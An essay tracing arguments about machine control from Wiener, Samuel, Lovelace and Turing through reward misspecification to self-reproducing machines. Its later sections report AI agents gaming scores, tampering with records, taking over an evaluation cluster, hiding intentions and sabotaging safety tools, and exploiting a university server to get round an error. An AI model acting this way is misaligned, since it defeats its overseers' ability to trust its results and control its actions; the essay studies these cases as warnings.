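In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. The article, published in May, began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959. Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, so they laughed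 at Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind. Wiener had come to think that as machines improved, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer".

Samuel's program probably contributed a good deal to this change, since it was Wiener's main evidence. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were clearly better than the people who had programmed them, and that they therefore escaped their makers' "completely effective control". People who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the way they weighted their strategy. Wiener allowed that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine, but this might happen long after the machine had finished its task.

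He made the program sound stronger than it was. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) quotes him as saying elsewhere that checkers programs already played better than a master until the end game. But Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that even a greatly improved version could not outplay masters. The program did win one publicized game against Robert Nealey in 1962, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the game a historic event whose importance people later exaggerated.

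By 1964 Wiener had also softened his account of Samuel's contest with the machine. He said that Samuel was no checkers expert and that the machine had beaten him rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel had started winning again after some instruction and practice. But Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune* that October, reported that the program "now consistently beats him". Perhaps the program had improved again after Wiener finished his book in the summer of 1963, or perhaps either Wiener or Burck had out-of-date information.

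Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of the machine's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, yet it had won for a time. This isn't quite conclusive, because people can lose to machines they understand perfectly well, as the designer of an adding machine will lose to it at adding. Samuel's own paper contains better evidence. He wrote that he had given the program a list of features whose correct signs and relative weights were unknown, and he found out which ones it had come to favor by having it print them at intervals.

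Wiener never gave up his earlier view that the fault would lie with people. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in a 1964 interview whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was "definitely" such a danger if people failed to take a realistic attitude. He blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. But he no longer claimed that machines were too crude for it to happen.

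### Lady Lovelace's objection

The belief that Wiener rejected was more than a century old. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had not ruled out more original machines. She had described one design, and nothing she had seen gave her reason to expect more. In response to the claim that machines never do anything really new, Turing doubted that people do either, since a person's original work may only be the growth of a seed that a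 teacher planted.

Turing found it more useful to ask whether a machine can ever take people by surprise. He said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. A critic could reply that he should have been more careful. But Turing also thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assuming that as soon as a mind grasps a fact, it grasps all the fact's consequences. If that were true, nobody would need to do mathematics. Samuel's program is a stronger example than Turing's lapses, because Samuel could not have worked through thousands of positions for every move, however careful he was.

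Later in the same paper, Turing returned to Lovelace and compared an ordinary machine given an idea to a piano string struck by a hammer, which sounds briefly and then falls silent. An atomic pile below a certain size behaves similarly when a neutron enters it, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing asked whether some minds are like the larger pile, so that one idea sets off many more, and whether people could build a machine of that kind. He did not claim to have proved that they could, but he expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

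### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply to Wiener, which he called a refutation, appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the passage excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

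Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces press coverage of both sides, with newspaper clippings about Wiener's warnings and a 1960 story in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains would not take over. Samuel's employer sold computers, so he had an interest in being reassuring, but he also knew more about learning programs than almost anyone at the time. He kept to his position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment, whereas Wiener expected an increase.

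Samuel gave *Fortune* a fuller version in 1964. According to Burck, he explained that the program beat him because of its memory, accuracy and speed, and that it used only techniques a person could have known. He expected that programs would one day modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show a machine how to do these things, and for that they would need a still greater understanding themselves. He thought that instructing a machine in "the art of being intelligent" would take a higher order of intelligence than the machine would have, and that people, as the originators, would necessarily stay on top.

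Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Samuel was still arguing with Wiener in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death. P. R. Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, had asked Samuel to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper from about 1952. In drafts of his comments, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed. Wiener had written there that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel contrasted the paper with Wiener's 1960 article, which he thought showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He told Masani that he had found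 it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

By 1981 no machine had escaped anyone's control, and Samuel could fairly say that computers had done a great deal of good. But his drafts weaken his own argument. Samuel attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 to a belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. He then described how fast those limits were disappearing, with a million circuit elements soon to fit on a chip one centimeter square, and remarked that this would have made Wiener's obsession much worse. If Wiener was calm because he thought computers would stay limited, their progress gave him a reason to change his mind that had nothing to do with paranoia.

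### Caused by the programmer, and still unforeseen

Samuel's sentence about what comes out of a machine is true if it means that everything a program does follows from its instructions and data. Wiener agreed in 1964 that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense". But if the sentence means that the programmer already knew or intended the result, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. After 42 games in his second series of tests, the program gave the largest weight to a feature that combined mobility with control of the center. The weight followed strictly from Samuel's rules, but he had not picked it.

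Geometry works the same way. Euclid's axioms in a sense contain every theorem of his geometry, but someone who writes them down may be unable to prove even one of the harder theorems, and can still be surprised by them.

This also removes the need to choose, as Samuel proposed, between magic and an illusory will. A person can believe that a machine follows its rules exactly and that the people who wrote the rules could not work out where they would lead, without taking any view about human freedom. Some of Samuel's colleagues willingly accepted the conclusion he thought absurd. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first artificial intelligence programs, told Burck that people are no more or less determinate than computers, since their genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward.

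Samuel's point about will is better, because it is true of the program he built. Learning could change how the program tried to win, but it could not give it a goal other than winning or make it stop playing checkers. Samuel had fixed the legal moves and the value of a lead in pieces, and these were constraints in the sense Wiener had explained in 1954. The program's surprises were all in tactics and strategy. Samuel's point is a good answer to the fear that a calculating machine will one day rebel out of resentment.

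Wiener's argument, however, required only a machine that acts in ways its makers have not foreseen, on instructions that may not match what they intended. Such a machine needs no resentment, or will of any kind. Samuel himself had described such a case. If one sign in his program had been reversed, it would have become better and better at losing its pieces.

If Samuel is right that a machine's apparent intentions are really those of its programmers, including all the subsidiary ones it derives, then programmers are responsible for intentions they have never seen. Samuel meant to reassure people that a human being is behind whatever a machine does, but that person may be as surprised by the machine's behavior as everyone else.

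His weakest claim is that people must stay on top because they are the originators. Pupils regularly outdo their teachers, and Samuel was a mediocre checkers player whose program became better than he was. He also admitted that he could not program some of the concepts checkers experts seemed to use, because he had tried to define them and failed. He made up for his limited understanding of the game by knowing how to make a machine learn it.

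### Master chess, and the proofs of October 2026

Wiener passed on a forecast from his friends that a machine would play master-class chess within 10 to 25 years, which, counting from 1960, meant between 1970 and 1985. He declined to make a prediction of his own, saying he was no chess expert. The forecast proved accurate. In 1983 Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Labs, became the first machine to earn a master's rating from the US Chess Federation.

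Simon had been bolder, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1964 he told *Fortune* that he stood by the prediction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was skeptical of artificial intelligence, emphasized that a chess program had lost to a child in 1960. A newer program then beat Dreyfus himself, as Papert gleefully recorded. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

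Deep Blue won much as Samuel had said a champion program would, by calculating accurately at enormous speed, examining around 200 million positions a second. None of its builders could have beaten Kasparov, so the example doesn't support Samuel's idea that a machine's instructor must be more intelligent than the machine. Wiener's friends were wrong to think that people would lose interest in chess once machines reached master class, since huge numbers of people still play it.

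Mathematics has since provided a harder test of the claim that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). It had released a large batch of other results earlier that month. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that, for that batch, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

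People put a great deal into these models, including the training procedure, an enormous amount of human writing and the statements of the problems. They did not put in a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because nobody had one. If Samuel counted the proof as "put in" because it followed from what the models contained, his principle would no longer set any limit on what a machine can produce.

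The proofs also count against Samuel's view that people can make a machine more capable only by understanding more themselves. Today's language models are neural networks, which learn by adjusting very large numbers of connections. Samuel described this approach in his 1959 paper and said it should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he set it aside because the networks people could build then were tiny compared with those of animals. The engineers who later made the approach work did not first have to learn how to prove the theorems.

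The proofs do not affect Samuel's position on whether machines have a will. People decided which problems to set, and a model can prove a theorem without wanting anything. A proof is also an unusually safe kind of surprise, since mathematicians can take as long as they like to check it before anyone relies on it. Wiener was thinking of machines whose results would take effect before anyone understood them.

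## Why might a machine do what was asked and not what was wanted?

Near the end of his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener wrote that people should expect unsatisfactory results when two parties "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose without fully communicating what it is. He was concerned with cases in which one party was a person and the other was a machine.

### A warning with conditions

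In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that people had better make certain "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. This is the second half of a conditional sentence, though on its own it sounds like a rule for every machine. The first half restricts it to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with after starting them, because the action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to step in before it is complete.

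The argument therefore holds only if people have left out part of what they want, cannot find out in time what the machine is doing, and cannot reverse it afterward. The purpose has to be exactly right at the start only when all three conditions are met, because nobody can then correct it later.

If any of these conditions is missing, a badly stated purpose is usually just a nuisance. A thermostat follows its setting literally, but someone who sets it too high soon feels hot and turns it down. A computer can calculate a budget from the wrong assumptions in a fraction of a second, but the accountant can correct them and run it again before anybody spends money.

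In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained why it is so hard to specify a purpose exactly in advance. People normally start with only a rough idea of their goal and use feedback to reach it, comparing each partial result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. If a designer seals the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designer has to foresee every step, because people can no longer catch a mistake partway through.

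### The paw, the broom and the genie

Wiener illustrated this problem with stories about magic. He called magic "singularly literal-minded" because it grants what a person asks for, even if the person meant or should have asked for something else.

His main example was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant major back from India shows a working-class family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers them £200. The parents wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send it away.

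The father got exactly the sum he named. He had not asked for his son to live, because it had not occurred to him that he needed to. Even if he had, the money might have come as compensation for his wife's death or the loss of his own hand. However many exceptions he added, he could not have covered every terrible way of getting £200. His other two wishes let him act again, and he could get rid of the ghost, but he could not undo the first wish and return to the evening before he made it.

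Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has a different fault. A sorcerer tells his apprentice to fill a water butt, and the boy, who is lazy, enchants a broom to fetch the water for him. The order is perfectly good until the butt is full. The broom then keeps going, and the boy has forgotten the words that stop it. Wiener pointed out in 1960 that it might not have helped if the boy had known where to look them up, because he could have drowned while searching his master's library. (Goethe's apprentice also splits the broom with an axe and ends up with two brooms fetching water. Wiener left this out, although it suits his argument.)

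The third story, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well. A fisherman breaks the seal on a jar and releases a genie whom King Solomon had imprisoned. The genie had at first meant to reward his rescuer, but over the ages he resolved to kill him instead. The fisherman survives by flattering the genie into showing that he can fit back inside the jar.

Wiener listed the tale of the fisherman and the genie among those about literal-minded magic, but it is about a different danger, a powerful agent that was never trying to do what its user wanted. The fisherman hasn't asked for anything, and the genie doesn't misunderstand him. The genie is acting on a purpose he formed before they met. The fisherman's escape is not very reassuring, since it depends on the genie being vain and rather stupid.

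In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), Wiener compared the monkey's paw to decision-making machines that cannot learn, which he called completely literal-minded. He compared the genie in the bottle to machines that can learn, which he said would be "in no way obliged" to make the decisions that people would have made, or would accept.

By 1964 he expected learning machines to be "similarly literal-minded" to magic. He did not explain the change, but both descriptions can fit the same machine. Samuel's checkers program found moves that Samuel had not foreseen, but winning remained its goal. Such a machine chooses its own means but pursues its goal literally. This is worse than literal-mindedness alone, because a machine that can find new ways to satisfy a badly chosen goal will find some that its designer did not think to forbid.

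### The bottle factory

Wiener's most ordinary example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day at 5 cents each and sells 6,000. Every day until someone checks, it adds 4,000 unsold bottles, which cost $200 to make.

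| Owner first checks after | Unsold bottles | Cost of making them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,000 | $200 |
| 30 days | 120,000 | $6,000 |
| 180 days | 720,000 | $36,000 |

The programmed goal is equally wrong in all three rows, but the owner who checks the factory after a month loses a sixth as much as the one who waits half a year.

The example also shows what Wiener meant by a colorful imitation. If each bottle sells for 8 cents, making more bottles makes more money as long as they all sell. The owner could go for years without noticing that he had programmed the factory for output when he wanted profit. Once the market can take only 6,000 bottles a day, the factory takes in $480 a day and spends $500, so it loses $20 a day while its production figures look excellent. If it made only 6,000 bottles, it would make a profit of $180 a day.

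The example is a poor illustration of a machine too quick for people, since six months is not fast and nothing prevents the owner from walking into his warehouse. But it does show that speed matters only relative to how soon somebody gets the relevant information, so a slow machine that nobody looks at can do as much damage as a fast one.

Purposes can also go out of date for whole societies. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that when hunger was the great threat, there was little danger in producing more food. Once hunger recedes, overproduction and waste become serious problems. He thought people had got away with crude ideas of what they wanted largely because they lacked the technical power to carry them out fully.

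### Winning on points

War worried Wiener most, because all the conditions in his warning could hold there. In 1960 he thought people might well use learning machines to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because by the time there had been enough of them, humanity would probably be extinct, and the weapons would have changed too. The machines would have to learn from war games, in which people decide beforehand what counts as victory.

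Wiener warned that if the rules for victory differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. He gave no scoring system, but a simple one shows the problem. Suppose a war game awards 10 points for each enemy missile site destroyed and subtracts 1 for each of one's own cities lost. A surprise attack that destroys 50 sites but leads to the loss of 100 cities scores 400, while staying at peace scores 0, so a machine built to maximize the score would attack.

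To fix this by subtracting far more for a city, the designers would have to put a number on hunger, disease and the demoralization of the survivors, which Wiener wrote in 1964 that people knew only by conjecture. He thought the conjectures would lean toward low estimates of the damage, because those who predicted the least could pose as patriots, while generals, admirals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that nuclear war was suicidal. So the people writing the rules of the game had reasons to forget to mention, as he put it, that the son should survive.

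He made the same point to U.S. News & World Report in 1964. He said the criterion had to be what people really wanted "and not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise, a computer could technically win the war while destroying everything.

Wiener did not show that any government planned to give a learning machine this job. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. In the magazine interview he went further, saying he had no doubt that people were considering it, since the ideas were already current. His argument about the scoring doesn't depend on whether he was right. A general staff that judged its human officers by the same points would have the same problem, although an officer might realize that his country would not survive and refuse to go on.

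### Knowing when to stop

Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if people lack information about what it is doing. He compared this to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because the muscles, tendons and organs no longer send information about the body's position. Wiener wrote that ataxia can disable a person as much as paralysis.

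A switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Wiener described a driver whose car runs head-on into a wall before he can react to what his senses tell him. This can happen even if the brakes work perfectly.

He gave two reasons why the operator of a learning machine might lack this information. The first is that the machine handles incoming data faster than people can. The second is that as machines take over more of the programming, designers and operators lose their understanding of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions and of what many of its moves are for. Someone who doesn't know what a move is meant to achieve can hardly tell whether it will cause harm outside the game. Slowing the machine down would help with the first problem but only partly with the second.

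Wiener thought that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. At the end of the article, he applied this to scientists, who act much faster than science develops. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of the process he contributes to. He may believe that science serves the ends he cares about, but he can only partly check. Wiener concluded that it was naive to assume that people should use new powers as quickly as possible.

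### Handles, critics and fail-safe devices

Wiener's remedies are all meant to restore the feedback that automation removes. The simplest is a way for a person to take over. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless there were "somewhere a handle" he could grab if he were heading for a tree. The handle works because a passenger can see the tree and has time to react. It would be much less use if the danger were invisible, or if the car reached the tree in a hundredth of a second.

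Wiener wanted a human critic for work in which nobody can write down what counts as success. His main example was translation. He didn't believe that linguists could give a machine complete rules for a good translation, then or in the foreseeable future. He suggested a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine translates it back, and an English speaker judges whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original.

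Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that passed the English along unchanged would score perfectly without producing any Danish. He therefore proposed that an expert translator teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. He thought the machine might eventually learn enough to work alone, apart from an occasional refresher course, but he still wanted an expert in the translation office whose judgment people could trust.

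He also thought the critic should come in early. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for the translator to choose from, instead of one finished text to correct. He wanted the same in medicine. A machine could pick out facts that bear on a diagnosis, but it did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. If people let it follow a closed, permanent policy, he expected "much ill health and many deaths" sooner or later.

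A critic needs enough time to judge and enough experience to judge well. Translators and doctors have both, but there are no experts in nuclear war, as Wiener repeated. He told U.S. News & World Report that people needed systems to show them what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. They should not want machines to tell them when to push it. Wiener's arrangement is better because a person still makes the decision, but the forecasts would have to come from the same conjectures as the war game, so they could be just as wrong.

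Engineers in the early 1960s put much hope in fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way. Wiener's example was a pump designed to empty itself when it fails, so that it doesn't explode under pressure. He considered such devices legitimate and useful against a particular danger that is already understood. They do little against a danger nobody has recognized, and dangerous situations "do not bear a label on their face". He said that fail-safe devices might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but were not sufficient.

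This criticism also applies to his own remedies, though less strongly. Unlike a fail-safe pump, a passenger with a handle or a translator with a pencil can respond to a problem that nobody listed in advance, if it becomes visible in time. That is the best argument for keeping a person in the process, but it gets weaker as machines get faster and their work gets harder to follow.

### The clever slave

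A machine might avoid these problems if it were intelligent enough to work out what its owner wants and obedient enough to do it. Wiener doubted that anyone could have both. He argued that slavery, besides being cruel, is contradictory. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions rather than obeyed their wishes.

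Wiener's example of the Greek slave is not enough to support a claim about intelligence in general. The slave had wishes of his own, presumably including a wish to be free. Samuel would have said that a machine has no wishes, and Wiener did not show that intelligence produces them. A very capable machine might have no aim except to help its owner.

But part of the argument holds even if the slave has no wish to rebel. Suppose a master asks his slave to manage the estate well. Every day the slave has to decide what "well" means in hundreds of matters the master never considered. If the slave understands the estate better than the master, the master can't easily judge his decisions, and in practice the slave runs the estate, however loyal he is. The master could demand to approve everything in advance, but then he'd have to do much of the thinking he acquired the slave to avoid. So Wiener's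 contradiction is better described as a trade-off, in which an owner gives up some control in return for help he can't fully check.

Wiener returned to the Greek philosopher slave in *God and Golem, Inc.* He wrote that gadget-minded people expected automation to relieve them of difficult thinking, as such a slave might have done for a Roman, and he called this "palpably false". A goal-seeking machine won't necessarily seek its owner's goals unless someone designs it to, and that design takes more thought than the old way of fixing problems as they came up.

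### Machines that understand the wish

The fables now seem dated in one important respect, because a present-day language model usually understands what people mean even when they put it badly. Someone who asks one for a quick way to raise £200 doesn't need to add that his son must not die as a result. Wiener assumed that the machine would know nothing about the user's purpose beyond what the programmer had put into it, which was true for a long time.

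His warning still applied in 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing program that researchers had trained with the wrong reward function, the rule that awards a score during training. The game was a boat race that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where it could hit the same few targets repeatedly, and it circled there without finishing the race. Like the enchanted broom, the program had no representation of what its task was for.

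A machine that understands what people want may still not do it, because understanding a wish is different from being trained to serve it. A salesman on commission may know exactly which cheap product a customer needs and still sell her the expensive one. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If the score sometimes rewards what people don't want, a system that understands people well may use that understanding to score higher, for example by producing work that only looks right to the person checking it.

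Developers have adopted something very like Wiener's human critic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This handles vague goals such as politeness or clarity much better than written rules would. But the raters' judgment becomes the standard, so if a rater misses a mistake, training rewards it. Developers also never write down the model's purpose, so they can't discover it by reading the program.

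Paul Christiano, who helped invent this method, is now among those most worried about where such training leads. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he asked how people had ended up in conflict with programs that they wrote to do what they wanted. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said people are in an escalating conflict with the AI systems they build. According to the host Rob Wiblin's summary of the argument, training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

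His main example came from July 2026. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his account of AI agents that cheated to get a good mark on a computer security test. They tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Wiblin, OpenAI was testing the agents, and they eventually took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Systems capable of this could very likely have explained what a test is for.

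Christiano had opened the first lecture with a much larger claim, that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control of the world within three years. He said that any number for this is a subjective opinion. The claim that training on scores produces cheating is much better established, and accepting it doesn't require accepting his dates.

Some models cheat far more often than others. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company, published a test of how often AI agents exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all the models, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives rates for two of the worst performers,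 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of the strongest models had the lowest rates, which suggests that more capable models don't have to cheat more. Developers can evidently do something about the problem. But the rates are still not negligible, since an agent that cheated 4.1 percent of the time and had 50 opportunities to cheat in a day would cheat about twice a day. And if Christiano is right that models sometimes learn from penalties to cheat more cleverly, a low score could partly reflect cheating that the test failed to catch.

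An earlier experiment suggests that the habit can lead to other misbehavior. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 on a model trained in real coding environments used to develop Claude. Anthropic traced the model's wider misbehavior to reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the task. The model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this. Because the model was experimental, the study shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in products. Such a model is closer to the genie, which had a purpose of its own, than to the monkey's paw.

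Most of the behavior Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 was more mundane. The company classed it as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and completed the calculations. Whoever set the task wanted the calculations, but surely did not want the model to break into a university's server to get them.

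Not every incident fits Wiener's argument. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The instruction was clear. The model made an ordinary mistake about how the website worked, which a more careful statement of the purpose would not have prevented.

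The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as Claude making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The people in charge had listed some exceptions and missed one, as the father with the paw would have done if he had tried to list exceptions to his wish.

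Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these incidents minimal, and it has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have cut off access at any time, but it first had to know there was a reason to. Haiku submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The tip never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center because the police had flagged it as spam.

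## Could machines reproduce themselves, and why did that trouble people?

People still had to build the learning machines that worried Wiener, so they could control how many there were. A machine that could build another with the same powers, including the power to reproduce, would remove that control. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that such machines were possible. The mathematician John von Neumann had reached the same conclusion in 1948 with a different and better argument.

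By then the idea was almost a century old. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it from the 1860s to the 1950s through newspapers, novels, science fiction magazines and a few scientific papers. A sheep farmer in New Zealand was the first writer to develop it at length, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Samuel Butler sailed for New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin soon after he arrived. On June 13, 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler wrote that a "mechanical kingdom" had joined the plant and animal kingdoms and was developing far faster than either. He traced its descent from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and suggested that pocket watches might one day make clocks extinct.

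In Darwin's theory, animals evolve because some leave more offspring than others. Butler thought machines evolved in a similar way, because people make more of the machines that serve them well and stop making the rest. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He wrote that people would always do this last job, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some.

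Butler ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If readers thought this impossible, he said, that proved their slavery had already begun. He could therefore treat any refusal as evidence that he was right.

Butler returned to the subject in two essays in 1865 and again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a remote people have destroyed their machines after reading a learned treatise against them. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 book *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, sets out Butler's answer to the obvious objection that machines don't breed. Clover cannot reproduce without bees to carry its pollen, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Butler reasoned that people are likewise part of the reproductive system of machines, and that most machines already come from other machines. Nobody has to intend the result,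 since people put enormous labor into making machines "breed better and better" because each improvement is profitable.

He also feared that if machines made the weak as capable as the strong, natural selection would stop favoring strong bodies, and the human body might waste away.

Butler's seriousness is hard to judge, and commentators disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or mocking him. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, called him "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler denied that he had meant to laugh at Darwin. He described the chapters on machines as an example of the specious misuse of analogy and hinted that his target was a different book, probably Bishop Joseph Butler's eighteenth-century defense of religion by analogy.

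Butler did not want anyone to break up the steam engines, and he knew his argument was too clever. But he returned to it three times in the next nine years, and in one of the 1865 essays, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he argued almost the reverse, that machines are extra limbs that have made people what they are. He seems to have been sincerely puzzled. His remark that people will keep improving machines as long as each improvement benefits them does not depend on the joke about steam engines mating.

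As early as 1948, Wiener took Butler's machines as a forecast of a real problem. He shared Butler's conclusion that machines could gain power, but in his warnings they do so by acting too fast for people to follow rather than by reproducing. When he did write about machine reproduction, he quoted Butler's joke that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg, but could not remember whether it came from Butler or Bernard Shaw.

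In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a machine that might make others like itself with slight accidental differences. Unlike Butler's machines, these would not need people to choose among them. Those best at finding fuel would last longest, and natural selection would operate on them as it does on animals. Hardly anyone heard of this, because the talk wasn't published until 1994.

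### Von Neumann's builder, copier and controller

In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall objected to all such schemes that no inventor builds a machine and expects it to evolve other machines more complex than itself. Von Neumann began from the same difficulty in a lecture in Pasadena, California, in September 1948, and *General and Logical Theory of Automata* explains why it seems so convincing. A machine that can build another must contain a complete description of it, and the equipment to read that description and carry it out. The parent therefore ought to be more complicated than its offspring, and machines ought to get simpler with every generation. But animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated animals from simpler ones.

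Von Neumann's answer adapted an idea of Turing's. In the 1930s Turing had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other, if someone gives it a description of the other machine on a tape. Turing's machine produces marks on tape, and von Neumann wanted one that produces machines. He imagined it in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float around in large numbers. The machine has three units:

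- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies, using parts from the reservoir.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description, like a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order.

If someone gives the machine a description of a pump, C has A build the pump and then has B copy the description. C puts the copy into the pump and releases it. The machine reproduces itself when given a description of A + B + C. A builds a second A + B + C, B copies the description, and C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything the original had, so it can do the same.

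Von Neumann had the description cover only A + B + C and used it twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he doesn't read. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a machine carrying a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on. The order of design isn't circular either, since the designer finishes A + B + C before writing its description.

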